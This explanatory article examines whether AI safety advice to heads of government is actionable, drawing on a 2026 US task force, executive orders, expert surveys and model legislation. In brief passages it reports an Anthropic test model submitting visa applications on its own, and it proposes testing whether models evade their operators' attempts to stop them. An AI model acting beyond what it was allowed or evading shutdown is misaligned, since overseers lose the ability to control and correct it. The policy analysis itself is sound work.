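# Actionable AI Safety Advice for National Leaders: Whether It Exists and What It Would Say

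## What makes advice to a national leader actionable

Advice to governments on AI safety deals with the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, either because somebody uses it to do great harm or because the people who run it lose control of it. Researchers, institutes, campaign groups and some of the companies building it have warned of this for years. A president or prime minister who believes them will still want to know what to do. Heads of government sign orders, appoint people, spend money, talk to other governments and send bills to legislatures. Advice is useful to them when it specifies which of these to do and how.

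On 4 October 2026, US President Donald Trump put the question to his own officials by announcing a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its name, the Super Intelligence Force, follows a late-September order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to answer. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new law or rule.

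### The systems and the risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 as examples in the summer of 2026, and developers have released newer ones since. A rule needs a more precise definition than "most capable". An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 uses the category "covered frontier model", and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains that a model falls into it when its skill at hacking and similar tasks passes a threshold that officials set through a classified process.

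Another way to draw the line is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for today's language models is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which it trains). A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Regulators like the measure because a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

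One of the two kinds of risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. Governments worry most about weapons, especially biological ones, and attacks on computer systems. In April 2026 a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The same ability can help defenders patch flaws or attackers break in.

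Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and that those people cannot readily stop them. The first case before the task force, as Stan describes it, was a much milder form of this, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the White House that expert opinion "varies widely" on whether a system that nobody can shut down is years or decades away, or will ever exist.

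### Who gives the advice

Advisers disagree, and some of them would be subject to the rules they advise on. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, used its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) to ask for a moratorium on future systems that might escape human control, including any that could improve or copy themselves, and for a compulsory off-switch in all advanced systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, thought the most plausible catastrophes of the next four years lay in biology and cybersecurity, and wanted a stronger government testing institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). Both groups fear a catastrophe, but their advice would have a president do quite different things.

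Other submissions had other priorities. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, addressed the American lead and competition with China as well as managing risk. According to a comparison by Just Security, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that agencies rushing to adopt AI might waste money on "snake oil", and asked for independent oversight of its use in national security. Companies have their own agendas. The first of the three pillars in a Google policy paper is the economic promise of AI. A laboratory's advice may still be right, and its staff may know more about the models than anyone in government, but a leader has reason to discount it where safety and sales conflict.

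Much academic work stops short of advice, even though it might look like the neutral source. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and with what levers, and work that makes proposals. It notes more organised literature on the technical side of clarifying the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

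The history of the June order shows how the rival advice plays out in practice. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft in May but cancelled the ceremony after what Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. One reported objection was that the draft was "just something doomers wanted". The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before other partners received it. The signed order allows 30, a change that Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes to a compromise between the national security camp and the opponents of regulation.

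### What a leader can do alone, and what needs a legislature

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds officials, but it can bind a company only where Congress has already given the president or an agency some power over that company. The June order, number 14409, sets deadlines for officials and invites developers to take part. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reprints the text, which gives the body responsible for national security computer systems 30 days to prioritize their cyber defence and says developers *may* submit a model for testing. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president who favoured such a requirement could have left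 the clause out, but would still have had no federal statute requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model.

A leader's second power is making appointments. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that the task force's four leaders report directly to Trump and his chief of staff. These appointees can also use the powers of the offices they hold. Andrew Ferguson's trade commission can already sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Jay Clayton, who chairs the group, is the director of national intelligence, and intelligence agencies can find out things about models that neither a developer nor a foreign government would publish.

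A government can also put pressure on AI developers through procurement. Shortly before the Mythos preview, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and Tom's Hardware reported in June that the case was still open. Whatever its merits, the decision seriously hurt a developer and required no new act of Congress. Procurement may also work less openly. TechTarget suggests that the "voluntary" review of models may be an unofficial condition for companies that want federal contracts.

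A head of government can also negotiate abroad, share test results with allies and sign political declarations, although a US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. At home, a leader can persuade companies to make commitments. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary controls and audits. On 3 December officials and the signatories added dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses either date will probably not have broken a law, since the accord seems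 to carry no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out.

A leader needs a legislature for the rest. Only lawmakers can impose a new duty on unwilling companies, attach a fine or a prison term to it, forbid release without a licence, or set up an agency with its own powers and budget. In the renaming of AI, for example, Trump could tell agencies which words to use in their letters, but only Congress can change the definition in federal statute, so he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one and send it to Congress. The task force's charter allows for a legal duty on laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, but the task force can only recommend it. Several detailed bills now before Congress would impose duties on developers directly.

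This division is not always clear, for two reasons. First, old statutes often apply to new technology. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued in 2024 that federal agencies were not using all their existing powers over AI and should not wait for new legislation. Second, in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the prime minister normally commands a majority in the legislature, so new laws are easier to pass. A British minister can still fine a developer only if an act of Parliament authorizes it.

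### A working test

Advisers have a practical reason to work out the details of a proposal early. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the journalist Ezra Klein said he expected Congress to legislate on AI after some accident or scam. Lawmakers would then turn to proposals already "on the shelf" from sources they knew and trusted. Perhaps seven people read a given think-tank report, he said, but five of them may be the congressional staff who work on the issue. If he is right, lawmakers will probably pass over a proposal that doesn't yet specify an agency and a legal basis when the accident happens.

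The test that follows is this reference's own. It counts a recommendation as actionable if it answers six questions.

1. Actor: which official or body has to do something?
2. Legal power: what statute, constitutional power or contract lets them do it?
3. Coverage: which companies, models or agencies fall under the measure, in terms that a company's lawyer could apply?
4. Trigger or deadline: on what date, or after what event, does the duty begin?
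5. Check: who finds out whether people complied, and what happens if they did not?
6. Effect: what reason is there to think that the measure makes a catastrophe less likely?

Real recommendations vary in how well they meet these criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy* first proposes that the White House science office work with "a suitable agency" on a risk assessment for any frontier model before release. The science office advises the president and has no power over developers, so the proposal depends almost entirely on which agency is chosen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* is much easier to act on. It names the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and proposes standard safety thresholds in the department's purchasing, so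 it specifies who would act, with what power and when. However, its reach is much narrower because it covers only what the Pentagon uses.

The Future of Life Institute's proposed moratorium does badly on the first five questions. It would need a statute, and somebody would have to decide, before anyone had built them, which systems might escape human control. But if loss of control is the main danger, the moratorium does better on the sixth question than a Pentagon purchasing rule, because it acts on that danger directly and the purchasing rule hardly affects it.

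### From a slogan to an instruction

Suppose an adviser starts with "take AI risk seriously" and has to hand the president something to sign. The actor could be the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the president's policies across the agencies. For legal power there is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, in which Congress let the president set policy for federal purchasing. Coverage needs a line, and training compute offers one. CAISI can run the tests, and the check can be that nobody gets paid without them. With numbers chosen only for illustration, the instruction might read:

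> Within 90 days, the director of OMB shall require every new federal contract for an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to oblige the developer to give CAISI access to the model for at least 30 days before delivery. CAISI shall test whether the model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it evades its operators' attempts to stop it. No agency shall pay for a model until CAISI certifies that it has completed the tests. OMB shall report any exception to the president within 14 days.

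This passes the first five parts. It is weakest on the second, because the 1949 act is about economical and efficient purchasing, and a developer could argue in court that testing for weapons risk falls outside that purpose. Despite that legal risk, a president could sign this and an official could carry it out.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would have grounds to say that the instruction above would lower the risk, since it argued for the testing institute on the basis that regular assessments keep the White House accurately informed as the technology changes. Thirty days' notice that a model can break into a power grid's software gives people thirty days to repair that software. Klein raised the standard doubt in his interview. He was "very far from convinced" in 2023 that auditors understood the models well enough, and he feared that a completed audit would reassure people without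 good reason. Evaluators have had three years of practice since then, but they are also testing much more capable models. The instruction is open to Klein's objection because CAISI certifies only that it has finished the tests, so an agency may then buy a model that did badly on them. The adviser could add a failing grade, but would then have to say what score is too dangerous.

People who worry mainly about loss of control will object that the tests come too late. They take place before delivery to a customer, but a model can misbehave inside the company months earlier, as the one with the visa applications did in testing. A developer can also avoid the clause by not selling to the government. Trump objected that the May draft might interfere with the American lead over China, and the same objection applies here. Anyone who thinks a Chinese developer would be less careful if it took the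 lead will see the 30 days as an added risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register, in remarks repeated by Tom's Hardware, that the government could use a role in early access to models against companies in conflict with the administration.

Officials who agree on the goal can still disagree on this last part of the test. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. In November, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, officials of the same task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, because the fear of enforcement might keep them from sharing what they knew. Both times the aim was to get laboratories to report, but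 the October warning assumes that companies will do so if they fear punishment for silence.

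## The objection that nobody knows which policies would help

The officials on Trump's task force have decided that they want prompt reports from the laboratories. People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have often struggled to agree on even that much. For years, some of the best informed among them said openly that they could not tell whether the obvious policies would lower or raise the risk, and critics concluded that the field had nothing to offer a head of government.

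Critics who raise this objection may mean any of three things. Some mean that nobody can predict how a given policy would affect the risk. Others mean that the people warning about the risk have no plan, or that a rule written today will stay in force after the technology has changed. Answering one complaint may not answer the others, because an adviser can have a detailed plan and be wrong about its effects, or be right about them this year and wrong in three years.

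### Which way a policy pushes

Luke Muehlhauser ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic AI risk. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that one reason he could not spend the money as fast as he wanted was that he did not know what to fund. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and found "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be less dangerous. He suspected that there was less agreement than a few years before, though he said this might be because the field now had more veterans.

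The doubt is about whether a policy would help or harm, as well as how much. Muehlhauser weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories in 2022. By the time he wrote *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), he weakly expected them to do net harm because they would probably bring transformative AI closer, though he said that more analysis could change his mind again. He also warned that if grants for safety research have loose terms, the research may widen the gap between what models can do and the methods available for controlling and testing them.

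Muehlhauser's admission is striking because his job was to fund solutions, but it is narrower than critics sometimes suppose. He was judging goals as a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the distant future, and he wanted goals that would "clearly" improve the odds. A president faces an easier question when deciding whether a testing programme would make a biological attack less likely in the next four years. Even in 2021, Muehlhauser thought a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, such as particular lines of technical research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that a complex AI system is safe.

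There is also some doubt about how hard anyone had looked. Muehlhauser wrote that several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals to pursue and had made little headway. A reader called weeatquince replied that almost nobody had done the basic work. He had seen few lists of plausible goals and few attempts to plan for different scenarios or rehearse decisions in tabletop exercises, all of which are common in other areas of policy.

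The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Rethink Priorities, listed 53 possible intermediate goals. Rethink Priorities defined these as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In October and November 2022 it wrote to 229 people whom it believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 of them (47%) replied. It hoped that policymakers would be among those to use the results, but it left the findings out of its public post and put a summary in an online folder that people at first had to ask permission to open. It later let in anyone with the link, but still asked readers to follow a policy on sharing. There may have been good reasons for this caution, but a minister's staff could easily have missed the folder.

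Experts agreed far more when asked about laboratories. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what laboratories should do, and 51 replied. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do almost any mental task a person can.) About 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. In a summary, Schuett and colleagues reported majority support for every practice but one. This agreement makes it hard to believe that the field knows nothing. It doesn't refute Muehlhauser, though, because a person can think that a careful company would run such tests and still doubt that a law requiring them would do more good than harm. The experts were also giving opinions, and nobody had measured whether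 the practices lower the risk.

Holden Karnofsky, Muehlhauser's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had similar doubts, and said in February 2023 that most of the ways governments might get involved made him nervous, for three reasons. He thought too little was known about what the important future situations would look like. He expected governments to find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer made sense. And he feared that governments would focus on beating other countries to powerful AI, even though the systems might endanger every country.

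His suggestions were correspondingly modest. He asked governments to avoid premature action, including any big increase in research to make AI more capable, and to train and hire people who understood the worst risks. He wanted them to fund safety research through agencies with large budgets, such as the National Science Foundation, help companies guard against theft, and keep open the option of monitoring later. He also advised against putting terrible people in power, which is sound advice but not a policy that a sitting president can enact. His most concrete idea was to gather intelligence on how advanced other countries' AI was. A head of government could order this immediately, and the findings would be useful whether they revealed a danger or showed that there was no need to race.

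### Warnings without a plan

The best-known version of the complaint that advisers raise the alarm but have nothing to propose comes from The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 2025). Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been special adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House. Buchanan expected extraordinarily capable systems, close to AGI, within a few years and quite likely during Trump's presidency. Klein agreed, but was frustrated that whenever he heard this forecast and asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". He said that Biden's team had done very little to restrain the technology and that nearly everything it had asked of companies was voluntary. He wondered whether the two parties disagreed about anything more than tone.

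Buchanan answered that people should understand what a policy is for before they adopt it. He said it was "entirely intellectually consistent" to see the technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip export controls, which he called robustly good, and said the administration had also built institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, for its successor.

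This is logically right, since a hydrologist can predict a flood without knowing how to build a levee. But Buchanan's job had been closer to the levee builder's, and a president needs more than a forecast to decide what to do. When Klein pressed him, Buchanan did identify real choices the next administration would have to make: whether to keep leaving open models (ones that anyone can download and run) unregulated, whether to make voluntary safety testing compulsory, and whether to drop safeguards on military use to move faster. He declined to say with certainty what the answers would be in 2027.

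Klein was harshest about jobs, a subject outside catastrophic risk. Buchanan said that the White House had discussed the matter with economists, but that the discussion had remained an intellectual exercise because any serious response needed Congress, which was out of reach. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises. He had taken the same view in 2023, when he said that lawmakers use whatever proposals are already available.

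In that earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Klein himself had suggested that Congress tell companies "You need to achieve X before you can release a product". His example of X was interpretability, the ability to explain why a model produces the answers it does, and he thought a strict version could rule out every major system then in existence. That would have been far more drastic than anything Biden did. Klein was more cautious three days after the Buchanan episode came out, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), he replied that officials should first decide what they wanted the AI to do. When Cowen proposed laying off staff, Klein said he would like to see a little of what this AI looks like before starting mass firings. His answers about the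 workings of government were not very different from Buchanan's. Klein did make a practical suggestion about medicine, which was to make it easier to test drugs in animals and people, since AI would soon propose many more of them.

A week later the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who had once worked for Klein, discussed the interview in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (Lee, 2025). He noted that lots of people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that means. That is a fair question for anyone who warns about AGI without saying what to do. But the essay's title was already out of date as a description of the whole field, because Muehlhauser had published his twelve ideas almost two years before.

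Others have since offered more. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a plan for a president in 2028 or 2029 who wants to make a deal with China to slow down. He also listed smaller steps for the meantime, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting how laboratories use their computers, for example by reserving 80% of the computing power for serving customers and leaving 20% for research. Another item is "enforcing or repealing export controls", which are opposite policies, and Kokotajlo leaves open which one to choose.

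### Rules that outlive their reasons

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously also want to wait before regulating it. One is Dean Ball, who was the lead writer of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan before he joined the Foundation for American Innovation. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. He still opposed most regulation because "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that once a rule exists, companies and agencies arrange themselves around it and a better arrangement becomes harder to reach.

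Ball's main example was open models. He fears that if only a few companies control the best AI, they may become too powerful for any government. Widely available models would be a counterweight, and a safety law that made open models impractical would remove it. But Ball said that he might be wrong, and that open models might turn out to be terrible. He thinks nobody yet knows enough about the economics of the technology to say, and that a government that guesses could bring about the outcome it was trying to avoid. He also gives a technical example. Future systems may learn on the job by holding enormous amounts of text in view or by changing their own internal parameters, and he expects the two designs to need completely different rules.

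While in government, Ball had seen old rules unintentionally get in the way of using AI. Some agencies that had cut staff could have spent the savings on AI to do part of the work, but AI came under the IT budget and they could not move the money there. Freedom-of-information laws, which let the public request official records, can cover an official's questions to a chatbot, so young staffers used their personal accounts instead.

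Advisers, like governments, can get stuck with outdated policies. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) warned campaigners against building mass support around particular demands, because the useful demands keep changing. Leicht lists several reasons they change, including how good Chinese models are and how much of a model's ability comes from computing done after its main training. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around rules for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, would have found its demand basically unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can drop an old demand quickly, but members of a movement tend to see doing so as betrayal.

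Ball doesn't use these arguments to justify doing nothing. He makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, and for well-understood threats in biology and cybersecurity. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but a year later he supported its successor, SB 53, because he had been impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Legislatures can limit the damage from a bad law by giving it an end date, as Congress did with the 1994 ban on assault weapons, which lapsed after ten years. Supporters of that ban would point out that good laws can lapse this way too.

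Waiting can also leave a government with outdated rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June 2026 that policymakers were finally becoming more willing to act, but that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Amodei sells that technology, so a leader may discount his urgency. But if he is right about the delay, the technology will not settle down while a government waits.

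### Helping without being enough

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what would help with what would be enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, showed how this happens in an essay in *Import AI 410* (Clark, 2025). A politician is preoccupied with a war and a possible trade crisis when an earnest young person with a PhD arrives to say that AI may kill everyone. The visitor compares AI development to a game of Russian roulette where the gun has an unknown number of bullets and chambers and fires every few months.

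Clark then describes the difficulties of responding. The politician's overworked staff must learn about AI without dropping any of their other work, and the experts they consult contradict one another. Export controls anger an industry and other countries. A new government institute needs money that other deserving groups wanted. If the politician tries to negotiate voluntary commitments, the companies will have more people and better information, and critics will say that the companies have captured the government. A new law uses up favours and gives opponents something to attack for years. If the politician does all of this, the visitor returns to say that these were the minimum steps to buy time, and that there are now more bullets in the gun. Clark writes that most feasible policies will look "wildly unsatisfying relative to the scale of the problem" to people who expect a catastrophe.

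A policy can be unsatisfying in this way and still be worth adopting. Clark's visitor says that the politician has "put more chambers in the gun". Suppose the gun had six chambers and one bullet, somebody spins the cylinder before each shot, and the policy adds a seventh chamber. The risk on each shot falls from 1/6 (16.7%) to 1/7 (14.3%). Few measures in public health or road safety save so many lives at once. But over ten shots the chance of survival rises only from about 16% to 21%, so anyone who cares about surviving would want to reduce the risk further. An adviser who says "I don't know what would solve this" may still know that a particular policy would reduce the risk.

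Muehlhauser's change of mind is easier to understand in these terms. In 2021 he was looking for goals that would clearly improve the odds. In April 2023 he offered twelve that he "tentatively" thought would do so. He wrote that much had changed, and that ambitious regulation was justified when half the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. His ideas for the United States, in brief, were to:

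1. control exports of frontier models, and restrict some online access to them;
2. require security features on advanced chips, which could let officials check compliance or shut a chip down remotely;
3. track advanced chips, and require a licence to gather large numbers of them in one place;
4. track the development of frontier models, and require a licence for it;
5. require laboratories to guard those models better against theft;
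6. require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor;
7. fund particular kinds of research on controlling, understanding and testing models;
8. fund research on defensive information security;
9. let laboratories cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law;
10. require reports of some incidents, as in aviation;
11. clarify when developers are liable for harm;
12. create ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly, such as a power switch with no network connection.

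Muehlhauser disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. He also warned that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the ideas on the list in enough detail to carry it out at once, and that any of them might turn out to do net harm. Given these warnings, the list was evidence that he had become willing to recommend policies he thought were good bets, not that anyone had learned since 2021 which policies would clearly help. Leaders routinely make decisions on that basis. For example, few finance ministers could say that a tax cut would clearly help.

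The list does less well on the practical parts of the test for actionable advice. It is reasonably clear about whom the rules would cover, but it mostly omits which official would act and under what law. One reader asked for a version addressed to the CIA or the National Security Agency, which he thought could act on bolder ideas because they have more freedom than regulators.

Tyler Cowen's objections went further. He could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them loosely, but he saw the chip features as a step towards "a complete surveillance society" that would drive computing underground, and he opposed making the suppliers of a general-purpose technology liable for harm. He also asked why the list had so many new regulations and no cuts to the government subsidies that speed AI up. Muehlhauser had partly answered this in a note, saying that being able to slow AI later, during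 the most dangerous period, mattered more than slowing it in 2023. That explains why he gave priority to tracking and off-switches, but it is a weak reason for leaving the subsidies in place.

### What it is worth to find out first

Muehlhauser's tracking, testing and incident reports would all tell a government things that it does not know. There is a simple way to show why that can be valuable even when nobody can say which policies work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the world is one way and add 2 points if it is another, and that the two are equally likely. A leader who adopts it blind can expect to gain

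½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0.

Now suppose that the leader can find out which world it is before choosing. If the policy would help, the leader adopts it and gains 2 points. If it would do harm, the leader leaves it alone and loses nothing. The average is

½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

The policy is worth nothing on average, but knowing whether to adopt it is worth one point. A real study would sometimes be wrong. If it gives the right answer with probability *q* in either world, a leader who follows it gains 2*q* − 1 points on average. A study that is right three times out of four is worth half a point, and one that is right half the time is worth nothing.

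Not knowing which policies would help is itself a reason for policies that gather information, and people who agree on little else have supported them. Karnofsky wanted intelligence on foreign AI. Buchanan's team built a testing institute, and Ball, who helped write policy for the other party, supports transparency rules.

Finding out whether a policy would help takes time, however, and the delay may reduce the policy's benefit. Suppose the leader thinks the policy is three times as likely to help as to do harm. Adopting it without finding out is now worth ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 point, and learning the truth first would raise that to 1.5. If the delay uses up more than a third of the policy's benefit, the leader does better to act at once. The leader also can't always choose when to act, and the moment may pass before a year-long study is finished. In a comment on Noosphere89 (2025), *Difficulties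 of Eschatological policy making*, a post that shared Clark's essay, a reader recalled that in early 2020 staying at home to avoid COVID went from sounding crazy to being the consensus in about two weeks.

Governments could avoid the delay by adopting a policy, watching what happens and repealing it if it does harm. Go back to even odds, and suppose that repeal succeeds with probability *r*, before the policy has done much damage. The policy is then worth

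½ × 2 − ½ × 2 × (1 − *r*) = *r* points.

Acting now would be as good as learning first if governments could always undo their mistakes, and worth nothing if they never could. Ball and Karnofsky are in effect saying that *r* is low, meaning that governments can rarely undo their mistakes.

Both approaches assume that somebody can tell whether a policy is working. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht points out that AI safety has no such measure, because nobody can observe a change in the risk of extinction. He thinks even apparent progress can be counterproductive, such as when companies seem to show restraint by no longer releasing their most advanced models and using them only internally. Tests and incident reports are better than nothing, but they measure what models do, and somebody still has to judge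 what that means for the chance of a catastrophe.

Gathering information can also leave behind rules that nobody can get rid of. An office set up to monitor one kind of model may keep doing so after the danger has shifted to other kinds. Clark wrote in 2024 that "Policy is a ratchet" (quoted in Willison, 2024), and he guaranteed that the public would not get back any power it gave to governments. He still stood by an earlier recommendation that governments monitor AI and measure how its abilities grow, so he evidently thought this power was worth giving up permanently.

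Information is useful only if it can change a decision. The report that Trump's task force commissioned from the president's science advisers could be useful if a bad enough finding would lead the task force to recommend a law.

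## The reply that ideas exist but lack drafts and backers

People who have tried to get AI safety laws passed often explain the shortage of usable advice differently. They say researchers have had plenty of ideas, but hardly anyone has turned one into a document that a legislator could introduce or an official could sign, or goes to see those legislators and officials. If they are right, the field's funders should pay for more drafting and lobbying, even if that leaves less money for research.

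### Whether there was anything to ask for

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discussed the 50 to 70 meetings Akash had with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Akash came away thinking Congress had no fixed views on AI policy and that many people there wanted to learn. Commenters on the post argued about whether the field had known what to ask Congress for.

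A reader, Zach, wrote that until recently people in AI governance had "very few policy asks for government". Zach recalled someone who was gaining influence in government but left to do research because the field had nothing for them to ask for. Zach mostly agreed with Muehlhauser that policy requests came once researchers had done enough groundwork. Another reader thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had simply made officials curious enough to ask for suggestions.

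One reply to Zach doubted that the proposals had become much more concrete. The commenter took "concrete" to mean close to the text of a bill, an executive order or a treaty, and by that standard even Muehlhauser's 12 ideas were high-level. A paper can recommend something and then list five considerations that might overturn it, but a bill has to specify what will happen. Someone also has to pick the agency, which many researchers find dull. A bad bill can do more harm than a bad paper, and the commenter thought the field had therefore discouraged too many people who could have written good bills.

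These are the impressions of a few insiders, but they suggest that an official who asked for help before about 2022 would have got very little.

### Drafting a bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, set out to write the missing draft. It wanted a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware and have the power to shut down frontier development in an emergency, which it called a "stop button for AI". By the time of *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, and his colleague Jakub Kraus had met more than 50 congressional staffers and were still working on the draft.

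One of the questions the team heard most was which Cabinet department would run the new office. Green-Lowe says this led them to study the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that writes technical standards and now houses CAISI, is not a regulator, and its employees told the team that it had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. The Center concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024. Green-Lowe doubts that a literature review would have revealed NIST's reluctance, because academics rarely write about what NIST wants. An adviser who wants CAISI to punish developers as well as test their models will face the same difficulty.

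The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated office and emergency powers. The draft gave opponents specific provisions to attack. Neil Chilson wrote in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would regulate harmless systems such as weather-forecasting models and make open-source projects track their users. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* called both claims false and pointed out that the bill explicitly exempted such models. Anyone can settle that dispute by reading the bill, which would be impossible if the proposal were only the word "licensing". The Center for AI Policy (2025) later released a new version.

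Green-Lowe wants researchers to be just as specific. He says they should write that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time agents to collect annual reports on where all of Nvidia's H100 and A100 AI chips are, instead of writing that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register them. He also listed 11 "orphaned" policies that nobody had worked out in enough detail. One was a promise by the government not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for agreeing on minimum safety standards. Lawyers had proposed this in 2021, but as far as he knew nobody had written the letter for the responsible official to sign. He included a failure of his own group. The Center's co-founder wanted to make developers carry insurance, but the Center never settled how much they should carry.

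More drafts exist now. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan, for instance, specifies which state laws it would override and ends the override after three years, according to ArcaMax. The Center itself ran out of donors, and in 2025 Green-Lowe announced that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe blames the orphaned policies on how the field divides its labour. Using job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out technical researchers, government employees and his own staff of ten. Many researchers also brief officials, but when he assumed that they spend a tenth of their time on this and do it half as well as a professional advocate, the ratio was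 still almost three to one. He did not publish the list of names, and he had an obvious interest in the result because he was raising money for an advocacy group. But he explained his method clearly enough for others to repeat the count.

Green-Lowe explains why the ratio of researchers to advocates matters with a formula in which the value of the field's work is roughly *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of its ideas and *P* the power of its advocacy. Excellent ideas therefore have no value if nobody promotes them. If, for simplicity, *Q* is proportional to the share of staff doing research and *P* to the share doing advocacy, his count of 78% and 22% gives 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17. An even split would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, almost 50% more. Three advocates per researcher would give only 0.19, though that probably understates the value of advocacy, because new advocates could also use papers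 from earlier years.

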